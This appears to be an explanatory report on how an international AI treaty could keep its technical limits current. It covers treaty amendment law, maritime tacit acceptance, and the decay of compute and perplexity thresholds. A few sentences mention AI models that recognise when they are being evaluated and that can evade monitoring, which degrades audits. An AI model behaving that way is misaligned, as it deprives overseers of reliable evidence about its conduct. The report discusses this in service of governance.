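# How an AI Treaty Could Be Kept Current: Amendment Procedures, Technical Annexes and Review

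## What does it take to change a treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments have used treaties to ban chemical weapons, phase out gases that damage the ozone layer and set safety rules for ships, and several groups have now drafted treaties that would limit artificial intelligence (AI). Such a treaty would need technical details, which might include a cap on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train an AI model (a training-compute threshold), a list of chips that governments must track, or a definition of the systems it covers. AI changes fast enough to make these details obsolete within a few years, and the ordinary way of changing a treaty can also take years.

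Negotiators faced this difficulty long before AI, and treaties on shipping, chemicals, health and arms control contain various shortcuts around it. Each shortcut departs from the general law of treaty change, so its advantages and drawbacks are hard to see without knowing that law.

Most of the general law on treaties is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. The United States never ratified it, but the convention's amendment rules codify customary law, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

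### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first agree on the wording, a step called adoption, which does not bind any state to carry out the text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption needs the consent of all the states that drew up the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

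Signature usually does not bind a state to the treaty's duties either. A state that signs subject to ratification promises only to refrain, in the meantime, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The binding step is ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* distinguishes this act from ratification at home. A parliament may "ratify" a treaty, but the state takes on no international duty until its government also delivers a signed instrument of ratification. The time between signature and ratification lets governments win approval at home and pass any laws they need. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, which accounts for much of the slowness of treaty change. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

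Governments deliver their instruments to the depositary, the state or organisation that has custody of the treaty. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. The work is mostly clerical, but the depositary also determines when enough states have ratified a treaty or an amendment for it to take effect.

A treaty normally sets the condition for its own entry into force, the moment it becomes binding. The statute of the International Criminal Court required 60 ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in one of its annexes, and it is still not in force because some of those states have not ratified it. If a treaty sets no condition, it enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented. A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it.

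Many treaties have several parts. A protocol is a further treaty that supplements an earlier one, often with its own list of parties and its own amendment rules. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls ozone-depleting substances, supplements a more general ozone convention of 1985. An annex, which some treaties call a schedule, is an attached part that holds technical lists, numbers or methods. It is as much a part of the treaty as the main articles, but the parties can often change it more easily. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limits any annex added after its entry into force to lists, forms and other descriptive material of a scientific, technical, procedural or administrative kind, which prevents parties from using a new annex to add duties. The parties make joint decisions at a regular meeting called the conference of the parties. A treaty body is any organ that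 a treaty sets up, such as a conference, council, secretariat or technical committee.

### The default rules on amendment

An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to amend a treaty "by agreement", and that agreement follows the same rules on adoption, consent and entry into force as a new treaty. In effect, the parties must make and ratify a second, smaller treaty to change the first.

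Article 39 does not require all the parties to agree. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the text, left that requirement out deliberately. The commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that treaties had come to have so many parties that unanimous amendment was "virtually impossible". States had already revised a treaty without unanimity in 1906, when they updated the 1864 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers. The new convention replaced the old one among the states that ratified it, and the old one stayed in force for the rest.

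Article 40 makes this practice a rule for treaties with more than two parties. Anyone proposing to amend the treaty for all parties must notify every contracting state, and each state has a right to help decide how to respond and to take part in the negotiation. The International Law Commission knew that groups of parties had often revised treaties without consulting the others, but it refused to accept this as the law. In its view, the duty to perform a treaty in good faith implies a duty to consult the other parties before changing it.

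Being consulted on an amendment does not give a party a veto, and under Article 40(4) the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Suppose an AI treaty with no amendment clause bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and the parties later negotiate an amendment that lowers the limit to 10^25. States A and B accept the amendment, state C does not, and the amendment's terms allow it to take effect without C. Without such terms, it would take effect only once every state that negotiated it had accepted. A and B must now observe the lower limit toward each other, while the old limit still applies between C and each of them. If state D later joins the treaty and expresses no view on the amendment, Article 40(5) makes it a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with C.

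For some treaties this patchwork does little harm. If two states agree on customs rules for each other's lorries, two versions of the treaty can run side by side for a long time. This does not work as well for a limit on training runs, because A cannot train the same model under one limit towards B and another towards C. In practice A keeps to the lower limit, which benefits everybody, while C goes on training above it without breaking any promise. The rule fully protects C's right not to be bound without its consent, but it puts the states that accepted the change first at a disadvantage.

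Article 41 covers changes that some parties make only among themselves, without offering them to the rest. They may do this if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, and it must not depart from a provision essential to the treaty's overall purpose. The parties making the change must notify the others before concluding their agreement.

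These conditions are most restrictive for security treaties. The International Law Commission gave the example of a side agreement that changes the substance of a disarmament treaty, which it considered impermissible. Two parties to an AI treaty therefore probably could not agree to let each other exceed the common training limit. An agreement to stay further below the limit seems more likely to be permissible because it takes nothing from the other parties, although the Commission's example does not distinguish between loosening and tightening.

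### What the treaty itself provides comes first

These default rules apply only where the treaty has no rule of its own. Article 40 begins "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", and the International Law Commission described its contents as "residuary rules". Drafters can make amendment easier or much harder than the default. They can also decide that an amendment, once in force, binds every party, including those that voted against it.

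Most modern treaties contain an amendment clause, and many stay close to the default. The 1985 ozone convention is a typical example. Any party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The conference of the parties tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, may adopt the amendment by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting. Governments must then ratify it. The amendment enters into force 90 days after three-quarters of all the parties have ratified it, and only among those that have.

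When an amendment needs ratification by a fraction of the parties, the number required can change over time. The United Nations *Treaty Handbook* explains that the Secretary-General counts the current parties, not those at the time the conference adopted the amendment. If two-thirds of 90 parties must ratify, the amendment needs 60 ratifications. If 30 more states join the treaty while the amendment is pending, it needs 80. A treaty that attracts new members can therefore become harder to amend.

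Amendments that bind only the states that accept them also create what the United Nations handbook on final clauses calls "different regimes under the same treaty". The handbook recommends that amendments bind every party when they change the constitution of a treaty body. A council, for example, cannot have eleven members for some states and fifteen for others. The handbook also warns that clauses allowing amendments to bind every party may cause domestic legal problems for some states.

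### Two treaties that are hard to amend

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) is a World Bank institution that administers arbitration between foreign investors and states. Under Articles 65 and 66 of its founding convention, any contracting state may propose an amendment. Two-thirds of the members of the Administrative Council, where every member state has a seat, must agree to send the proposal out for ratification. Every contracting state must then ratify it. ICSID (2026) counted 158 contracting states at the end of 2025, and any one of them could block an amendment, whether its parliament rejects it or never votes on it. The contracting states have never amended the convention.

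The commentary *The ICSID Convention* describes an earlier, less strict draft, which required unanimity in the Administrative Council only for amendments that would create new obligations or make fundamental alterations, and a majority for all others. A working group proposed requiring ratification by all states instead, and the proposal passed by a large majority. Some of the Executive Directors later argued for more flexibility but lost. Requiring every state to ratify has advantages, since all states remain under the same text and none is bound by a duty it did not accept.

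ICSID has remained workable because most of its procedural detail sits outside the convention, in rules that the Administrative Council can change by a two-thirds vote with no ratification afterwards. According to ICSID's *Rules Amendments*, the organisation put its most recent revision, the fourth, to the vote on 20 January 2022. The member states approved it on 21 March and it took effect on 1 July. Those five months exclude drafting, which had begun well before January, but they give a fair idea of how quickly a change can take effect when it doesn't have to wait for 158 governments to ratify it.

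The UN Charter can be amended without unanimity, but it gives a few states more power than the rest. Under *Chapter XVIII*, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of the members must ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". With 193 members, that means 129 ratifications, including those of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of these five can block an amendment by not ratifying it. An amendment with the required ratifications binds every member, which could include as many as 64 states that never accepted it.

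Members have amended the UN Charter a few times, always to make room for a growing membership. According to the dates in the United Nations' introductory note to the Charter (1945), the enlargement of the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council took a little over 20 months from adoption in December 1963 to entry into force in August 1965. A second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council, the most recent amendment, took 21 months and entered into force in September 1973.

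The remaining amendment is the most instructive for anyone who plans to put numbers in a treaty. The 1963 reform raised the Security Council's membership from eleven to fifteen, and the majority it needs for a decision from seven votes to nine. Article 109, which gives the Security Council a vote on calling a conference to review the Charter, still had the old figure of seven. The General Assembly noted in United Nations resolution 2101 (1965) that the reform made it necessary to amend Article 109 as well. Correcting that one number took a second round of ratifications and almost 30 months, longer than the original reform had taken. The members corrected only the article's first paragraph. The third still refers to "any seven members", but this does no harm because it concerns a proposal for the General Assembly's agenda in 1955.

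### Who decides, and whom the change binds

The ICSID Convention and the UN Charter are both hard to amend, but only the ICSID Convention lets any member block a change. An ordinary UN member can be bound by an amendment it voted against and refused to ratify. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, a state that rejects an amendment cannot stop the others from adopting it among themselves, but it remains under the old text.

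Other treaties combine these elements in ways that the International Law Commission noted in the 1960s. Under the 1949 convention on road traffic, an amendment adopted by two-thirds of a conference comes into force for every party except those that declare they do not accept it. Under a convention on rail freight across frontiers, amendments come into force for all parties unless at least a third of them object. Both conventions treat silence as assent, the idea behind tacit acceptance, but a state that objects under the rail convention is still bound unless enough others object too.

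Faster procedures can work through an annex, a vote of the conference or a standards organisation outside the treaty. Each must specify who decides on a change and whether the change binds a state that disagrees.

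## Which parts of an AI treaty would go out of date, and how fast?

The kinds of technical detail in an AI treaty would not all go out of date in the same way, and the right procedure for updating the treaty depends on what has to change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that includes most of these kinds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), forbids large clusters of AI chips outside monitored facilities and restricts some research.

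Limits like these become less effective even if nobody breaks them. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A limit on cluster size also weakens because new chips do more work than old ones. The MIRI draft accounts for faster chips by measuring clusters in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, but it doesn't account for better algorithms.

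Lists go out of date when somebody invents something that isn't on them. If negotiators had listed restricted research in the summer of 2024, they would probably have concentrated on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. That September, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A list limited to pretraining would have missed much of the research behind that rise. A list of permitted techniques would instead keep harmless new methods illegal until the parties added them.

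Broad definitions last longer, but some depend on how developers train models. Whether "training run" covered reinforcement learning made little difference when nearly all the compute went into pretraining, but now it can make a large difference. The definition also has to specify whether the compute spent on an older model counts when a developer starts from that model or trains a new one on text it generated.

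Test methods may go out of date fastest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many of the standard benchmarks have become obsolete. Tests of a model's behaviour also become less reliable when the model can tell it is being tested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects models to become more aware of evaluations and the main methods of auditing their behaviour to degrade further. If a treaty named a particular test, inspectors could still be running it long after they had stopped learning much from it.

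### What a delay costs

How quickly a training limit goes out of date depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If a model takes C FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take C/g next year and C/g^L after L years. If the parties leave a limit of T FLOP unchanged for L years, it will permit models that would have needed T × g^L FLOP when the limit was set.

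If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and g is 3, then after two years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit was set. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both 2025 models are over the limit. At g = 3, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit about 15 months after its release, and gpt-oss-120B about 18 months after its release. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year.

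An unchanged limit loosens by the following factors at different values of g:

| g | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |

The delay runs from when negotiators settle on a number, which may be years before the treaty takes effect, until a new number binds the parties. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit would already be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement came into force. UN members took almost 30 months to correct one figure in the Charter. At g = 3, a delay that long would loosen a limit by a factor of about 16.

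Limits on cluster size loosen too. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two years at g = 3, the same 16 chips could match the model those four years would have produced in just over five months of training.

All these figures assume that g is constant and applies equally to small and large training runs. Some improvements may help mainly in very large runs, in which case a low limit would loosen more slowly than the table shows.

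### How large is g?

A g of 3 is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which gives a g between 1.8 and 5.3. Over two years, a limit might therefore loosen by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to 28.

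*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. It yields estimates of algorithmic progress that are somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Some difference is to be expected, because benchmark scores reflect reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, while the 2024 study measured only how well models predict text. The new estimates could also be too high, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests.

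The value of g could rise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that many recent gains had come from better algorithms as well as more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

The rate at which AI gets cheaper to use is different from g. The price of using a model that reaches a given benchmark score can fall because chips get cheaper or because a developer builds a smaller model. A small model can take more compute to train than a large one, if the developer trains it for longer so that it will be cheap to run. If the price fell tenfold in a year, anyone who put 10 into the formula would conclude that a limit loosens 100-fold in two years, even if the compute needed for training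 had hardly changed.

A treaty can also try to reduce g. The MIRI draft restricts research on AI algorithms because better algorithms would make models more capable even with a ban on large training runs. If the restriction cut g from 3 to 1.5, then over two years a limit would loosen by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. At g = 1, it would not loosen. But research is harder to monitor than chips, and the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

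Without such a restriction, developers could keep making discoveries that the limit stops them from using at full scale. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes this point about a different kind of cap, but it applies equally to a compute limit. Others could steal the unused discoveries, or a company that broke the limit could use them to catch up very quickly. A faster amendment procedure would help little, since the algorithms would still be known after the limit was lowered.

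### Compute spent after training

A limit on training compute does not cover the operations a model performs when people use it. A reasoning model can perform far more of them on a hard problem, trying several approaches and checking its work, and it often does better as a result. A developer that has reached the training limit can therefore still get more capability by running the finished model for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the way to make models more capable, just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

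Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning and more compute to run models. These changes came within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which Epoch AI suggests may be why.

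Compute spent running a model can also contribute to training. A developer can let a model work on hard problems for a long time, keep the correct answers and train the next model on them. Unless the treaty's definition of a training run includes the compute used to produce those answers, most of the compute won't count toward the limit.

Even a full count of training compute can be a poor guide to which models are most capable. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26 FLOP as its threshold, and McCandlish said a threshold at that level could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union already uses.

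On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning and called them bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If the best models need less compute than outsiders had assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures cover only "most" of the models, so the largest ones may have used more. The disclosure is a smaller problem for a low limit than for a high one. A run just under 10^26 FLOP would fall below a threshold of 10^26, but it would still use almost a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft.

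### The dispute over what to measure

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) in the text before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

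One advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that a treaty limit based on it would not loosen as pretraining algorithms improved. Perplexity falls when a developer improves its pretraining, whether the gain comes from more chips or a better algorithm. Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

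Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. In the same piece, Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since each limit would still bind until developers had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. A treaty built on this idea would need a procedure for raising its limits as well as lowering them, and a body to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

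Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes these drawbacks.

The most serious drawback is that loss does not reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability measure Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Kaplan adds that a limit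 on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

OpenAI's own data support the main objection. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. Parties using perplexity to decide when to update their treaty would have seen little reason to do so.

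Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss partly explains the shape of the curve, and the company acknowledges that its test data are limited. If the acceleration is real, a treaty that lowered its limit by a fixed percentage each year could fall behind within months.

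Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast a perplexity limit would go out of date. It compares the capability scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models with the perplexity of the base models they were built from. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

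Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would catch this trick easily but might not catch subtler ones without reading the developer's training code and data.

Comparisons between companies can mislead even when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers its models' perplexity per token and would put them closer to any fixed limit. A shared set of test texts and a correction for token length would solve most of this problem. Ivanov made such a correction, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build the shared set fairly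 easily.

A deeper problem is that perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each choose between two answers. The first always favours the right answer but gives it a probability of only 51%, so its perplexity is about 1.96. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten, but only 40% in the tenth, so it gets that one wrong. Its perplexity is about 1.11, so a perplexity limit would treat the less accurate model as the more advanced.

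Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a treaty would be meant to control, but nobody can measure a finished model's capability until the model exists. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, and inspectors can check the figure against the chips. This is a strong reason to keep a compute limit, despite its faults, in a treaty that has to stop a run in advance.

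The parties may still want to replace or supplement the measure later, and a power to change the number would not be enough. A clause that lets them lower the threshold from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 does not obviously let them switch from FLOP to perplexity. Such a switch could also be harder to agree on than a lower number, which tightens the rule for every developer. A new measure changes which developers reach the limit first, and governments would know which countries those developers came from.

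## How does tacit acceptance work, and when do states resist it?

Under tacit acceptance, an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object before then. Only governments that oppose the change have to act, by objecting in writing. The procedure has been used for more than 50 years in treaties overseen by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping.

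### What tacit acceptance replaced

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety rules for ships on matters such as hull construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, the International Maritime Organization's introduction to its treaties. One reason was that such a rule normally required more acceptances to amend a convention than to bring it into force.

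In the end, governments put all six sets of amendments into a new convention, SOLAS 1974, which took effect in May 1980. The changes agreed in 1966 had taken more than 13 years to become binding.

Under the 1974 convention, a party's silence counts as acceptance of an amendment, whereas previously it had the effect of a rejection. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, of which 60 accept an amendment, 20 object and 70 never reply. The amendment would fail under the old rule, which requires 100 acceptances, but pass under the new one, because 20 objections are too few to stop it.

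### The procedure in SOLAS

Under Article VIII of SOLAS, reprinted in full in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the amendment procedure begins when a party proposes a change. IMO's Secretary-General must circulate the proposal at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to SOLAS, even one that is not an IMO member, may take part in the committee's discussion and vote.

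Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. With 150 parties, 34 votes could be enough if only 50 attended.

The Secretary-General then sends the text to all the parties. The amendment counts as accepted two years later, unless the committee chose a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds vote when it adopted the text. A resolution reprinted in the UK government's *TS 7.2020 Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) set 1 July 2019 as the acceptance date for amendments that the committee had adopted in May 2016.

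The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object during the acceptance period, which would take 51 objections in a treaty with 150 parties. It also fails if the objecting parties together have at least half the gross tonnage of the world's merchant fleet, so a few states with very large fleets can block a change that everyone else wants.

If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months after the acceptance date for every party that has not objected. A party that accepts the change but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee allowed for that when it adopted the amendment.

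An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months from sending out the text to entry into force, or at least 30 with the standard two-year period. IMO says that amendments generally take 18 to 24 months. That is fast for a treaty, but algorithmic progress of about threefold a year would still loosen a training limit by a factor of five to nine in that time.

Amendments to the main articles or to the annex's first chapter still require explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they bind only the parties that accept them. The amendment procedure is in Article VIII, one of the main articles, so the parties cannot use tacit acceptance to loosen the rules for tacit acceptance.

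Article VIII also protects existing ships. Unless an amendment expressly provides otherwise, new rules on ship structure apply only to ships that are at an early stage of construction when the amendment takes effect, or that are begun later. This gives governments less reason to object, but it delays the benefit, because ships can stay in service for decades.

### Blocking a change and opting out of it

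A collective block stops an amendment for every party, while an individual opt-out exempts only the party that objected. SOLAS provides for both, and its parties have seldom opted out. The i-law list has 58 sets of amendments adopted between 1981 and 2018, and its notes record only three states that departed from one. The United Kingdom objected to an amendment in 1993, and Egypt and Panama each delayed a change by a year.

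One reason may be that objecting carries a penalty. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet SOLAS rules, which other parties normally recognise. If a state objects to an amendment, the parties that accepted it no longer have to recognise the certificates of that state's ships on the matters the amendment covers. A state that only takes a temporary exemption keeps full recognition. France disliked the penalty enough to enter a reservation against its use on French ships.

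Opt-outs have mattered more in whaling. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a commission sets catch limits in a schedule, which it can amend by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. Governments have 90 days to object. If one objects, the others get more time to decide whether to object too, so that no government has to commit itself before it knows who else will be bound. The amendment binds every government that does not object, however many others do.

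In 1982 the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters. Norway maintained its objection, so it did not break the convention when it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

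A government that misses the deadline to object, or withdraws an objection and regrets it, has fewer choices. Japan, which had withdrawn its objection, left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, although several other members protested.

The International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to disease outbreaks, also allow individual states to opt out of amendments but do not allow a group of objecting states to block them for everyone. Amendments adopted by the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), bind every party that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. In June 2024 the Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus, including a new, higher level of alert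 called a "pandemic emergency".

Most governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, and the United States rejected them on 18 July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the changes would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy. The United States was already leaving the WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had not rejected them. They took effect for most other parties in September 2025.

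An earlier amendment to the regulations had shortened the period for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected this change, so the old period still applied to them and they had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 changes. An amendment meant to speed up later amendments can therefore leave the parties on different timetables.

The table compares these procedures with the one in MARPOL, IMO's treaty on pollution from ships. In all four, an amendment does not bind a party that objects in time.

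| Rules | Time to object | Objections that stop the change for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, most of the annex | 2 years, or another period of at least 1 year | More than one-third of parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage |
| MARPOL, Annex VI | At least 10 months | One-third of parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage |
| Whaling schedule | 90 days, extended if a government objects | None |
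| International Health Regulations | 10 months for most parties | None |

The rules for opting out or objecting vary between treaties. Governments can opt out of international aviation standards by giving notice that their own rules differ. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection can remove a proposed annex change from the faster procedure.

### The Net-Zero Framework

Tacit acceptance caused little controversy in shipping until 2025, when IMO tried to use it to introduce a price on greenhouse gas emissions. Shipping produces about 3% of the world's emissions, and in 2023 IMO's members set a goal of reaching net zero by or around 2050. Their plan, the Net-Zero Framework, would amend Annex VI of MARPOL, which deals with air pollution.

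Under the framework, large ships would have to meet two fuel emissions standards that tighten every year. Ships that miss them would have to make up the shortfall, mainly by paying into a fund run by the IMO. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs of the transition (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026).

MARPOL amendments go through two votes in IMO's environment committee. The committee first votes to approve a draft, which needs only a simple majority. It later votes on adoption, which needs two-thirds of those voting, and only parties to Annex VI can vote. IMO counts 108 parties, so objections from 36, a third of them, would block an adopted amendment. Otherwise, it could take effect 16 months after adoption.

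The committee approved the framework in April 2025. IMO usually works by consensus, but this time it held a vote. Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025) reports 63 in favour and 16 against. American diplomats had walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the plan. The committee scheduled adoption for a special session in October.

### The request for explicit acceptance

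On the second day of that session, the United States asked the committee to replace tacit with explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia argued that the slower procedure suited a proposal that had divided the members so deeply. The American delegation also accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate".

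Supporters replied that IMO had used tacit acceptance for over 50 years, that they had designed the framework with it in mind, and that nobody had questioned it until that day. They also worried about the effect on later amendments. Brazil's delegation said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and according to IMO's website, most amendments that required explicit acceptance had never entered into force.

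MARPOL already allows the committee to choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment to an annex, although Lloyd's List called the request a change to the rules. With 108 parties, explicit acceptance requires 72 governments to accept, so the framework would fail if 37 did nothing. Under tacit acceptance, 36 would have to object in writing to stop it. Explicit acceptance would therefore have made the framework much more likely to fail, because governments are more likely to put off accepting an amendment than to oppose it formally.

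Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and the chair acknowledged this before passing the matter to a drafting group. The request for explicit acceptance was partly a tactic of the framework's opponents, but China seemed to favour it too, despite having supported the framework. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reported that many member states backed the proposal, and that some had already doubted whether MARPOL, a pollution treaty, was the right place for an economic measure. IMO's legal division had advised that MARPOL could be used for one if the parties chose to.

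### Two deferrals

On 17 October the committee voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the session for a year, so it never voted on adoption. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*, by the engine-industry association CIMAC, reports 21 abstentions and attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) says that the IMO secretariat suggested the delay.

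Pressure from the United States probably changed some votes. In the week before the session, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with port bans, visa restrictions and sanctions, according to Ship & Bunker's *Climate Groups Urge Panama to Back IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Panama, which has more ships on its register than any other country, had voted to approve the framework in April but voted at the session to postpone it. Panama, Liberia and Argentina later proposed an alternative with no carbon price and no fund.

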